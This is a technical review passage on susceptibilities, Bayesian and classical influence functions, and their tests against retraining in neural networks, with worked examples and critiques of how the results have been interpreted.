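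At β = 0.10 the magnet is hot and the spins look random, while at β = 0.70 it is cold and nearly all of them point the same way. The spins change from disordered to ordered around the critical value, β ≈ 0.44.

For their two-region experiment, Elliott and Murfet used a 20 × 20 grid and removed spins down the middle column to form a wall with a one-site gap. They joined opposite edges of the grid, so a longer route also connected the two halves. They picked one spin in the left half as a probe and calculated its covariance with the total spin of each half, using 20,000 sampled configurations at each temperature.

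By the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, β times this covariance is the rate at which the total spin of that half would change with a magnetic field applied only to the probe. The formula has no minus sign because a field lowers the energy of spins that align with it, whereas extra weight on a token increases the penalty for its loss.

When β was below about 0.2, both covariances were small because the spins were nearly independent. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the covariance with the left half grew quickly while the covariance with the right half stayed small. The ratio of the left covariance to the right peaked at more than 25 near β = 0.35, which was clear evidence that the probe was in the left half. Near the critical value of β, the ratio fell towards 1.

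The contrast fades because the correlation length, the distance over which one spin influences others, grows with proximity to the critical temperature. At moderate temperatures this distance is short, and little influence gets through the gap. Near the critical temperature it spans the grid, so whole regions on both sides of the gap align and flip together. The probe is then correlated with spins on both sides, and its covariances no longer show where the wall is.

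At still larger β, both covariances collapsed in the simulation. Elliott and Murfet explain that the sampler had become trapped in configurations where most spins pointed up, or in ones where most pointed down. The exact distribution includes both, so its covariances would be large.

The three-region experiment used several probes at once. Elliott and Murfet closed off the edges of the grid and built a horizontal wall, with no gap, across the right half. This made three regions: A, the open left half; B, at the top right; and C, at the bottom right. B and C each border A, but the wall separates them from each other. With two probes in each region, the covariances form a response matrix with six rows and three columns. At β = 0.44 its approximate entries were:

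| Probe | Total spin of A | Total spin of B | Total spin of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper probe in A | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| Lower probe in A | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
| Both probes in B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| Both probes in C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

The largest entry in each row corresponds to the region that contains the probe. The entries near zero show that B and C are almost disconnected, and the moderate entries in the first column show that both connect to A. The two probes in A also have different rows, because the upper one is closer to B and the lower one is closer to C.

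This grid kept its contrast at a temperature where the two-region grid had lost most of it. A likely reason is that this grid's wall had no gap and its edges did not join, so B and C could influence each other only through A.

For a neural network, data points take the place of the probes and components take the place of the regions. The analogy supports the basic idea, but the experiment was easier than the real task in one respect, because Elliott and Murfet already knew where the regions were and computed the total spin of each. The matrix then showed which region each probe belonged to and which regions were connected. In a network, researchers must choose the components before they measure anything, and a poor choice could hide the structure. In the two-region experiment, the same wall was obvious at β = 0.35 and almost undetectable at 0.44, so what a network's susceptibilities reveal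 may also depend on t.

### What a first-order response leaves out

A susceptibility is the slope of a curve at one point, and the curve may bend. In the two-pattern model we can compare the exact average of L with the straight-line prediction, 0.05 + h t χ:

| Fraction h of extra data | Extra A, exact | Extra A, predicted | Extra B, exact | Extra B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0476 | 0.0475 | 0.0526 | 0.0525 |
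| 0.5 | 0.0400 | 0.0375 | 0.0667 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.0333 | 0.0250 | 0.1000 | 0.0750 |

At h = 0.1 the prediction is nearly perfect. If we replace all the data with A, the prediction overstates the fall in the average by half. If we replace all the data with B, the average rises by twice the predicted amount. The responses to these large changes differ in size even though the susceptibilities to A and B are equal and opposite.

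The bend depends on the second derivative, which is t² times the average product of three deviations from the mean, one of φ and two of ΔL. A susceptibility is a covariance, so it keeps only the first-order response and contains no information about the bend. The straight line is generally a good approximation as long as t h ΔL varies by much less than 1 across the posterior. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) studies a hierarchy of response functions that arises from varying the temperature instead of the data.

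This example is unusually simple because both patterns have the same best weight, w = 0. If q′ is very different from q, the trained weights w* may not be a minimum of the loss under q′. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only a small shift in the data towards each new text collection, which is the 10% mixture in their check of the averaging property.

First-order results can still indicate the direction of a larger change. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a 15-million-parameter transformer trained on random grids, each with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. Here h is a physical parameter that controls how densely the sites are filled, and the derivative can be taken at any value of h, not only at zero. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make it easier to learn about such paths. Retraining the network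 on data biased towards sparse grids made it learn to produce these paths faster, and a bias towards dense grids slowed it down. This confirmed the direction of the effect but did not test its size.

Moves to a different solution are harder to detect. Suppose the loss had a second valley at w = 5, as deep as the one at w = 0. With γ = 100, the pull towards w = 0 makes the bottom of the second valley e^1250 times less probable than the bottom of the first. Samples from the localized posterior would never reach the second valley, so a data change that made it much deeper would leave the measured covariances almost unchanged. Elliott and Murfet compare the localized posterior to the sampler trapped in one orientation of the magnet.

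A very small change in the data can switch the full posterior from one solution to another. *Patterning* notes that, by the free-energy formula, the posterior favours whichever of two equally good solutions has the lower LLC. With a million examples and a difference of ½ in LLC, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. A change in the data that gave the higher-LLC solution an advantage of 0.000007 in loss per example would cancel this preference, and a slightly larger one would reverse it. Susceptibilities measured around the lower-LLC solution would not show how close the posterior was to switching.

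## Susceptibilities and influence functions

When the observable in a susceptibility is the model's loss on one example, the susceptibility estimates how that loss would change if another example counted slightly more in training. Statisticians have estimated such effects with influence functions since the 1970s, and researchers have compared influence functions with the results of retraining. Those comparisons directly test whether a covariance of losses predicts the effect of different training data.

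### The classical influence function

In 1977 R. Dennis Cook published a method for detecting the observations that most affect a linear regression. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions to deep learning in 2017.

To derive the formula, suppose that training has found a minimum w* of the empirical loss L_n. Now give example i a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes L_n(w) + εℓ_i(w) instead. The gradient is zero at the new minimum w(ε):

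∇L_n(w(ε)) + ε∇ℓ_i(w(ε)) = 0.

Let g_i be the gradient of ℓ_i at w*, and let H be the Hessian of L_n there. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H w′(0) + g_i = 0, so w′(0) = −H⁻¹g_i.

The gradient g_i determines which way example i pushes the weights, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move before the rest of the data stops them. By the chain rule, the loss on a query example j changes at the rate

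IF(i, j) = −g_jᵀH⁻¹g_i.

This is the classical influence function. A negative value means that more weight on example i lowers the loss on example j. Removing example i corresponds to ε = −1/n.

For instance, take a model that predicts the same number w for every example, with loss ½(y − w)², and train it on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The minimum is at their mean, 3, and H = 1. At w = 3 the slope of the loss is 2 for the example 1 and −3 for the example 6, so the influence of 6 on 1 is −(2)(−3) = 6. Removing the 6 should therefore lower the loss on 1 by 6/3 = 2. If we retrain on 1 and 2, w moves to 1.5 and the loss on 1 falls from 2 to 0.125, a drop of 1.875.

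### Damping and approximate curvature

The derivation needs a minimum with an invertible Hessian, and the two-weight network f(x) = abx has none. Upweighting one example generally turns the network's cross of zero-error weights into a hyperbola ab = c, where c is proportional to ε. Every point on the hyperbola is a minimum, so weights starting at (0, 2) have no single new minimum to move to. The distance from the origin to the hyperbola is √(2|c|), which grows like the square root of ε, so its rate of change at ε = 0 is infinite.

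The usual repair is damping, which replaces H with H + δI for a small positive δ. With δ = 0.1, the inverse curvature is 0.244 instead of 0.25 in a direction of curvature 4, and 10 instead of infinity in a flat direction. Damping is equivalent to adding the penalty (δ/2)‖w − w*‖² to the loss, so the formula describes a model that is penalized for moving away from its old weights as it adapts to the new data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Juhan Bae and colleagues showing that such repairs make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example and retraining.

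The Hessian is also too large to store. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's Hessian using two much smaller matrices, which in this case have a million entries each. It then corrects the eigenvalues of the result. Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to compute influence functions for large language models. The true Hessian does not factor exactly this way, so some error remains however much data one uses. A cruder method, GradSim, drops the Hessian and compares only the gradients of the two examples.

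### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single minimum with an average over the localized posterior. Their Bayesian influence function (BIF) is

BIF(i, j) = −Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j].

By the covariance identity, β times the BIF is the rate at which the posterior average of ℓ_j changes as example i gains weight. The per-sample susceptibility with ℓ_j as its observable is almost the same quantity:

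χ = −Cov[ℓ_j, ℓ_i − L] = BIF(i, j) + Cov[ℓ_j, L].

The two differ because a susceptibility increases the weight on example i by reducing the weight on the rest of the data, while the BIF increases it without changing the other weights. The additional term does not depend on i, so both quantities give the same ranking of training examples for any query.

Kreer and colleagues show that the BIF reduces to the classical formula when the model is regular. At large t, the posterior is then close to a Gaussian around w* with covariance (tH)⁻¹. Writing u for w − w* and H_i for the Hessian of ℓ_i, we can expand the loss as

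ℓ_i(w) ≈ ℓ_i(w*) + g_iᵀu + ½uᵀH_iu.

The covariance of the linear parts of ℓ_i and ℓ_j is g_jᵀ(tH)⁻¹g_i, so at leading order

BIF(i, j) ≈ −(1/t) g_jᵀH⁻¹g_i = IF(i, j)/t.

The covariance between a linear part and a quadratic part is zero because a Gaussian is symmetric. The two quadratic parts contribute a term proportional to 1/t², which shrinks faster than 1/t as t grows. Kreer and colleagues write the result without the factor 1/t because they sum the losses instead of averaging them, which makes their Hessian n times larger.

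If the posterior includes the pull of strength γ towards w*, its covariance is (tH + γI)⁻¹. The leading term is then the damped influence function with damping δ = γ/t, again divided by t. Localizing the posterior and damping the Hessian are therefore the same fix at leading order.

We can check the equivalence on the model that predicts a single number. Its posterior is normal with mean 3 and variance 1/t, and the BIF of 6 on 1 is exactly 6/t − 1/(2t²). At t = 3 this is about 1.94, while the classical formula divided by t gives 2.

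### When the two formulas disagree

The leading term disappears if either gradient is zero at w*. This happens in the two-pattern model, where the patterns A and B have losses (3/2)w² and (1/2)w². Both losses have zero gradient at the minimum, w = 0, so the classical influence of A on B is zero, but the BIF at t = 10 is −0.00375. The two values are consistent because extra weight on A narrows the posterior without moving the minimum.

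The classical formula also gives zero influence for every training example whenever the observable is L itself, because the gradient of L is zero at its minimum. The whole susceptibility then comes from higher-order terms, so evidence that influence functions predict retraining does not automatically extend to susceptibilities with L as the observable.

In a singular model, even the damped formula can miss influence between examples. At the origin of the network abx, the loss on every example has zero gradient, so the damped influence is zero for every pair. But if two examples both have x = 1 and y = 2, both losses fall as ab rises above zero, so extra weight on either example should help the other. With t = 1,000 and γ = 100, their BIF is about −0.0003. If we change the second example's y to −2, its loss rises with ab instead, and the BIF becomes about +0.0003.

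The covariance identity holds here even though the Hessian is zero. It also holds when w* is not a minimum, so one can compute the BIF at any point during training. But without a regular minimum, the BIF no longer has to shrink like 1/t or match the effect of retraining to a new minimum. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose t and γ.

The covariance formula was used in Bayesian statistics before it was applied to neural networks. Elliott and Murfet trace it to Gustafson's work on "local case sensitivity" and to later work on variational Bayes by Ryan Giordano, Tamara Broderick and Michael Jordan. Kreer and colleagues also credit Giordano and Broderick, along with Yukito Iba, for the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife. Kreer and colleagues' own contribution is to localize the posterior around one trained network and to apply the method to large language models.

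### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues first looked at pairs of tokens in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. They converted each covariance into a correlation between −1 and 1, since otherwise the tokens with the most variable losses would dominate. The strongest correlations linked words with related meanings, such as "she" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" with both "goals" and "motives". These examples are illustrative, so they don't establish how often the method finds such relationships. They also don't show that training on one of these tokens would change the loss on the other.

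Retraining tests influence scores directly. Kreer and colleagues trained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and computed influence scores from that one network. They then retrained the classifier from scratch on 100 random subsets of the data. For each subset, they predicted the loss on every test image by adding up the influence scores of the training images in the subset. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, averaged over the subsets.

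The BIF and EK-FAC did about equally well. The BIF was slightly ahead when there were few training images and slightly behind when there were many, and both beat GradSim and TRAK, which compresses the gradients. When Kreer and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the BIF and EK-FAC agreed closely within each seed, but the scores varied substantially from seed to seed. They conclude that either the linear datamodelling score is unreliable or influence functions do not fully capture the effect of individual examples.

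The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The average score was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for GradSim and 0.110 for the BIF. The standard deviations were all between 0.10 and 0.13, so none of the methods was reliable. They attribute the BIF's low score to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. This is plausible, since the result depended heavily on the sampler's settings. But 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over those settings, and it was still lower than the score of GradSim, which ignores curvature. The evidence from retraining is therefore much stronger for small image classifiers than for language models, which are the main subject of the susceptibility papers.

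Which method is faster depends on the task. EK-FAC has to fit its approximate Hessian once, after which each new query takes little compute. The BIF has no fitting stage, but it requires computing the loss on every training and query example of interest for each sampled set of weights. On CIFAR-10, EK-FAC was about five times faster. For the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the BIF was about a hundred times faster and used a similar amount of GPU memory. The stored results of EK-FAC's fitting stage took up 41 GiB for Pythia-2.8B. The BIF also gives the influence of every token on every other token from the same samples, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate pass for each token.

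The two methods sometimes disagreed even about the sign of an influence. For a photograph of a lemon, training images of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because images of oranges may help a network recognize fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another. If so, the sign depends on how fine a distinction one measures.

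### How influence changes during training

Networks often learn broad distinctions before fine ones, so the influence of one example on another may reverse during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one species from another.

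While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered that learning. The harmful influence peaked when the two groups separated in the network's hidden layer. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained the network without the dog, and again when they derived the influence mathematically. They had chosen the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, so part of the agreement comes from that choice. A damped classical influence function also showed the changes over time, so they are not specific to the BIF.

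Lee and colleagues then removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. This experiment changes the training itself, so it is the best evidence that the timing of an example matters.

Their theoretical explanation uses a posterior divided between an old solution and a new one. If the old solution has probability p, the covariance between two losses has an additional part,

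p(1 − p) × (change in ℓ_i) × (change in ℓ_j),

where each change is the difference in average loss between the two solutions. Suppose the new solution lowers the loss on example i by 2 and raises the loss on j by 1. At p = 0.5, this part of the covariance is −0.5, which adds 0.5 to the BIF. At p = 0.99 it adds only 0.02. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions differ most.

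However, the argument assumes that the posterior covers both solutions. The measurements used a posterior localized around one checkpoint, which would miss a distant second solution. The measured peaks are therefore consistent with the theory but don't show that this mechanism produced them.

Lee and colleagues also tracked how the influence between tokens changed as Pythia-14M trained. Delimiters such as opening and closing brackets at first helped the model predict one another, then made those predictions worse as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to grow around step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. Curt Tigges and colleagues had found that the induction circuit in Pythia models develops on a similar schedule.

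To see this more closely, Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured losses on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, while the influence involving the unrepeated halves did not. A standard measure of induction heads began to rise just before the influence did, so in this run the BIF showed the circuit forming but gave no advance warning. In another experiment, putting extra weight on induction patterns sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more when the circuit was starting to form than it did earlier.

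A score taken at the end of training therefore describes how sensitive the finished network is to a small change in its data, not how much each example contributed during training. An example could have been essential to an early stage and have little or even harmful influence by the end. The same limit applies to any susceptibility computed only from the final weights. Some other methods add up an example's influence over the whole of training, but helpful and harmful periods can then cancel out.

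### What influence scores measure

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a training example's high influence score is a sign that the model learned the relevant skill or fact from it, as many people would assume. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed from the training text every sentence they could find that contained it. They then trained one GPT-2-style model on all the text and another on the filtered text, and ran the influence tests only on questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. The removed sentences had evidently made a difference on those questions, so a good influence method might be expected to rank those sentences highly.

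They tested four grammatical phenomena, with up to 5.6 billion tokens of training text. One was the use of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself". Another was words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative sentence. In the largest model, removing sentences with such words from the training text cut accuracy on them from 86% to 54%. Facts were much harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on the facts it covered by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%.

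Sindlinger and colleagues then examined the ten training sentences with the highest scores for each question. They ranked the sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus their influence on the wrong one. On average, sentences with the property scored higher than the rest, but the share of them in the top ten varied widely:

| Property | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
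|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words that need a negative sentence | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, from a general text collection | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, was best for grammar. TrackStar, which uses compressed gradients and a simpler approximation to the curvature, was best for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard search formula based only on shared words. It found reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on questions, but it did worse in the other cases.

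Many of the other highly ranked grammar sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine forms. With K-FAC and Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top sentences, including some already counted in those two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues think the fragments ranked highly because the team had rescaled every example's gradient to the same size, which favours short texts.

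In these results, a high score often belongs to an example that does not contain the property in question, so a high score alone does not show that an example contains it. The scores may still be correct, because an influence function estimates a change in loss, and a sentence that mentions only Paris may well raise the probability of "Paris" as an answer. Testing this would require removing the top-ranked sentences and retraining. The experiments used small models and one random seed, and the filters missed some relevant sentences.

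There are two further doubts about the target itself, the effect of removing one example. This effect can be smaller than the random differences between two training runs. Removing examples one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If a fact appears in two identical sentences, removing either one may change little, while removing both may erase the fact from the model.

Both doubts also apply to the Bayesian version. Averaging over a posterior removes some of the randomness, but a posterior around one checkpoint does not include the differences between training runs. On CIFAR-10, BIF scores varied with the seed, as EK-FAC scores did. The BIF is also a first-order estimate for one example at a time, so adding up its scores can miss the joint effect of duplicates. It usually tracks the whole loss on a token, so it can also respond to anything the two examples being compared share.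 In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found that the training texts with the greatest Bayesian influence on a long answer largely shared common tokens with it, including full stops and the word "to".

The percentages in the table do not carry over to the BIF, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not test. The BIF's errors come from sampling rather than from an approximate Hessian, so it could do better or worse. The test would be straightforward in principle because covariance is linear. The difference between an example's influence on the correct answer and on the incorrect answer is minus the covariance of its loss with the difference between the two answers' losses. Converting covariances to correlations also rescales every example, so it might favour short fragments in the same way.

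## The susceptibility of one part of a network

The Bayesian influence function relates examples to one another but doesn't show where in the network they interact. Baker and colleagues therefore use a different observable, the excess loss when only one component's weights move and all other weights stay at their trained values.

### The component observable

A component C can be any subset of the weights, though researchers usually choose a natural unit of the architecture, such as an attention head. Write v for the weights in the component and u for all the others, so that the trained network is w* = (u*, v*). The component observable is

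φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)].

The bracket is the excess loss. δ is the Dirac delta function, an infinitely narrow spike at u = u* with a total area of one. It has meaning only inside an integral, where it picks out the points with u = u*. If the posterior is pictured as a cloud over a plane, with u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical, the delta function keeps only the vertical slice through u*. With a single outside weight, replacing the delta function with a bar of width 0.001 and height 1,000 centered at u* would give nearly the same average.

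The posterior average of φ_C is the density of the full posterior on the slice multiplied by m_C, the average excess loss among weights drawn from the slice. Multiplying m_C by t gives the estimate of the component's weight-refined LLC. The density is hard to compute, so in practice researchers divide it out.

A shift in the data can change both factors. If we differentiate their product, then divide by t and by the density, we get

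χ_C = −Cov_C[L, ΔL] + m_C (⟨ΔL⟩ − ⟨ΔL⟩_C),

where the subscript C marks averages and covariances on the slice. The first part is the response of the excess loss within the slice. The second part appears because the data shift moves the whole posterior, and this can put more or less of it on the slice.

For example, take a model with two weights, a and b, and two equally common patterns, P with loss 2a² and Q with loss 2b². The population loss is then L = a² + b². Let a be the component, with t = 10 and a flat prior. On the slice b = 0, the weight a has variance 0.05, so m_C is 0.05 and the variance of a² is 0.005.

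Extra weight on P gives ΔL = a² − b². The first part of χ_C is −0.005. The average of ΔL is 0 over the full posterior and 0.05 on the slice, so the second part is 0.05 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.0025, and the total is −0.0075. With extra weight on Q instead, both parts change sign and the total is +0.0075.

The second part depends on weights outside the component, so a head's susceptibility does not measure that head alone. This part is also proportional to m_C, so it grows with the component's LLC estimate. In a quadratic model like this one, with no interaction between weights, if a component had an LLC of 20, each direction outside it would count 20 times as much toward its susceptibility as each direction inside it.

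### The response matrix

Repeating the calculation with b as the component completes the response matrix for this model:

| Extra weight on | Component a | Component b |
|---|---|---|
| P | −0.0075 | +0.0075 |
| Q | +0.0075 | −0.0075 |

Each row of the matrix shows how the components respond to one data point, and each column shows how one component responds to all the data points. (Elliott and Murfet swap rows and columns.) A row can also represent a whole text collection, as the average of the rows for the collection's tokens. To first order, the matrix gives every component's response to any reweighting of these data points.

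Baker and colleagues treat a network's internal structure as, to first order, the linear-algebraic structure of this matrix. In the example, the matrix correctly pairs P with a and Q with b. But its second row is the negative of its first, so it contains only one independent pattern, although the model has two separate mechanisms. This is because the average over the data must be zero, which leaves only the contrast between the two mechanisms.

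The raw columns of a real network have different scales because the density that researchers divide out differs between components. Baker and colleagues standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Elliott and Murfet point out that this removes the unknown density exactly, because the density multiplies every entry in a column by the same number. In the example, the entries become −1 and +1. Gordon and colleagues then subtract each row's mean, which removes any response that all the components share.

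### Expression and suppression

Baker and colleagues say that a component "expresses" token y in context x when its standardized susceptibility is negative. Changes to the component that raise the overall loss then also tend to make y less probable, so the component seems to help predict y. When the susceptibility is positive, they say that the component "suppresses" y. Such changes then tend to make y more probable, so the component itself seems to make y less probable, perhaps by favouring another token.

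One head can express a token in some contexts and suppress it in others. In scientific papers, the susceptibility of head 0:0 to the token "to" falls into two clusters. It is typically positive where "to" is an ordinary English word, and negative where it is part of \to, the typesetting command for an arrow. On this reading, the head suppresses the English word and expresses the command.

The reading rests on splitting the susceptibility into two terms:

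χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy] + Cov[φ_C, L].

The second term is the same for every token, so subtracting the column mean removes it. Baker and colleagues conclude that only the first term matters, but subtracting the column mean also subtracts the first term's average. The sign of the result therefore depends on whether the token's covariance is above or below average, not on whether it is positive or negative. When Baker and colleagues name the remaining quantity, they also omit the minus sign that their interpretation needs, and Elliott and Murfet repeat the mistake.

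In the two-weight model, changing a has no effect on the loss for Q, yet the standardized value is +1, so by this rule component a suppresses Q. The value is positive because extra weight on Q takes weight away from P, and a is then less tightly constrained. A positive value may therefore mean only that a component does less for this token than for most others. The covariance of L with the token's loss inside the slice would help to distinguish this case from actual suppression. It is zero for Q and should be negative for a token that the component does suppress.

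Baker and colleagues also tested whether the signs of their susceptibilities matched an established notion of suppression. Earlier work classifies neurons by their direct effect on the output scores, which a model converts into next-token probabilities. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers them. If the two notions matched, a head with a negative susceptibility to a token should usually raise that token's score. For each head, they averaged the susceptibility to each token over its contexts and plotted it against the average direct effect of the head's neurons. The correlations were tiny and the slopes differed in sign from head to head, so they rejected the hypothesis that the two notions match.

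This test was coarse because averaging over contexts would mix the two uses of "to", and because a first-layer head can also act through the second layer, which a direct effect does not include.

A second comparison, with ablation, is more worrying for the interpretation. Ablation removes a head by setting its output to zero. If a head helps to predict a token, ablating it should usually raise the loss on that token. For the two heads and two text collections that Baker and colleagues plotted, the correlation between susceptibility and the change in loss after ablation was negligible. They reasonably take this as a sign that susceptibilities are not redundant, and ablation disturbs the network far more than sampling from the posterior does. But the most natural independent check still does not support the words "expression" and "suppression", so for now it is safer to treat them as names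 for the two signs.

### Is it a rate of change of the learning coefficient?

Baker and colleagues motivate the component observable by its link to the refined LLC, and describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of that coefficient. The two-pattern model with L = w² and t = 10 shows where the link breaks. With L fixed as the observable, its average under a fraction h of extra A was 0.05/(1 + h/2), which gave χ_A = −0.0025. The LLC of the shifted problem uses the shifted loss L^h = (1 + h/2)w² instead:

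t⟨L^h⟩_h = 10 × (1 + h/2) × 0.05/(1 + h/2) = 1/2.

This is the same for every h, so the rate of change is zero.

The appendix in which Baker and colleagues derive the link puts L^h inside the observable, unlike their definition. By the product rule, the two rates are related by

(1/t²) dλ̂/dh = χ + (1/t) ⟨ΔL − ΔL(w*)⟩,

where λ̂ is the LLC estimate. In the example the last term is 0.025/10 = 0.0025, which exactly cancels χ_A. For a component there is a further discrepancy, because the appendix ignores the change in the posterior's density on the slice.

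With the localized posterior that researchers use in practice, the two quantities can even have opposite signs. Adding a pull of strength γ = 20 towards w = 0 gives:

| | χ_A | Rate of change of the LLC estimate, divided by t² |
|---|---|---|
| No pull | −0.0025 | 0 |
| γ = 20 | −0.000625 | +0.000625 |

Extra weight on A makes the loss steeper relative to the pull, so this direction contributes more to the LLC estimate, which rises from 0.25. The extra weight also narrows the posterior, so the average of the fixed loss L falls.

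The claim also cannot refer to the exact LLC, which is always a rational number and so either stays the same or jumps as h varies. The observable's average on the slice, times t, does equal the refined LLC estimate before the shift. A susceptibility measures how a quantity that starts at that value responds to the shift, but the LLC itself may not respond in the same way.

### The argument about third derivatives

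Elliott and Murfet give a different account of what these susceptibilities measure. They take L as the observable and expand the covariance for a regular model. There is a short route to their result. Raising t slightly reweights the posterior by a factor that depends on L, so for any function f the average ⟨f⟩ falls at the rate Cov[L, f]. Therefore

χ_xy = −Cov[L, ℓ_xy − L] = d⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩/dt.

The susceptibility is the rate at which the token's average loss changes, relative to the population loss, as the posterior tightens around the minimum.

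Suppose there is one weight, and let z be its distance from the minimum. Near the minimum L is about (k/2)z² + (τ/6)z³, where k is the curvature and τ the third derivative. If τ is positive, the loss rises faster on the right than on the left, so the posterior leans to the left. For large t,

⟨z²⟩ ≈ 1/(tk) and ⟨z⟩ ≈ −τ/(2k²t).

If the token's loss has slope g and curvature s at the minimum, its average exceeds its value there by about g⟨z⟩ + (s/2)⟨z²⟩. Subtracting the corresponding average for L, which is 1/(2t), and differentiating gives

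χ_xy ≈ −(1/(2t²)) [(s/k − 1) − gτ/k²].

The first term in the square brackets is the curvature term that separated patterns A and B. The second combines the token's slope with the third derivative of L. With many weights, the expansion sums such terms over directions, and the flattest directions usually contribute most because k is in the denominator.

The second term can separate tokens. With t = 10, k = 2 and τ = 1, two tokens with average curvature but slopes of 1 and −1 have susceptibilities of +0.00125 and −0.00125. If L were exactly quadratic, both would be zero.

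Elliott and Murfet infer a nonzero third derivative from clusters or low-rank structure in the measured values. The purely quadratic two-pattern model contradicts this inference. The two-weight model, whose loss also has no third derivatives, is a stronger counterexample because it produces the structure they mention. In a larger version of it, a hundred patterns whose losses are various multiples of a² replace P, and a hundred whose losses are multiples of b² replace Q, all close to the original steepness. The rows of the response matrix then form two tight clusters, and the matrix has low rank. These clusters correctly show which patterns depend on which weight, and curvature alone produces them.

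Real networks surely have nonzero third derivatives. Most are also singular, so this expansion does not strictly apply to them. But the inference is unsupported unless one computes the curvature term separately and shows that it cannot account for the pattern. Changing t would not separate the two terms, since both shrink as 1/t².

Susceptibilities remain useful for interpretability after the correction, because it helps to know which data points constrain which weights, whether that information comes from second or third derivatives. The correction does weaken the argument that structured susceptibilities reveal something specific to singular models. The expansion also confirms the problem with the "rate of change" description. In a regular model without a pull, the LLC stays at d/2, so at this order a shifted observable would cancel the whole susceptibility, including the cubic term.

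### Structural Bayesianism

Using the posterior to study mechanisms assumes that a network's internal structure affects the posterior around its weights. If so, we could use the posterior to distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) argue for a version of this claim that they call structural Bayesianism. They argue that, by the usual principles of Bayesian model selection, we should prefer models that both predict well and have a favourable internal structure.

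Their argument concerns Turing machines, which are simple idealized computers. A universal machine runs any other machine by repeatedly reading its code from a tape. Murfet and Troiani let each reading go wrong with some probability. This turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous space, in which each ordinary program is a point and the nearby points are noisy versions of it. They then study

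H(w) = the average over inputs of (probability of a wrong output)².

Near a correct program, if every output probability is at least some small positive constant, the excess loss lies between two constant multiples of H. The excess loss and H therefore have the same LLC.

For each entry i of the code and each input x, let g_i(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry spoils the output. Then

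½ ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = E_x[g_i(x) g_j(x)].

So the Hessian shows which entries matter for the same inputs. It has an inverse only if every entry affects the output independently of the others, and Murfet and Troiani claim that typical programs are far from this. If a program handles letters with one part of its code and digits with another, no input depends on both parts, so the Hessian is zero for any pair of entries from different parts. A program that used the same code for both would not have those zeros, even if its outputs were the same.

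Error correction shows up in the geometry too. Take three entries with small misreading probabilities a, b and c, and three programs that give the same outputs when every reading is correct:

| Program | Probability of a wrong output | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the first entry | a | 1/2 |
| Needs all three entries | about a + b + c | 3/2 |
| Takes a majority vote of the three | about ab + ac + bc | 3/4 |

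The LLCs follow from the volume definition, with a, b and c restricted to nonnegative values. A single error cannot change the result of the majority vote, so every second derivative of H is zero. This fits Murfet and Troiani's finding that error correction removes low-order terms from the expansion of H and so puts an upper limit on the LLC.

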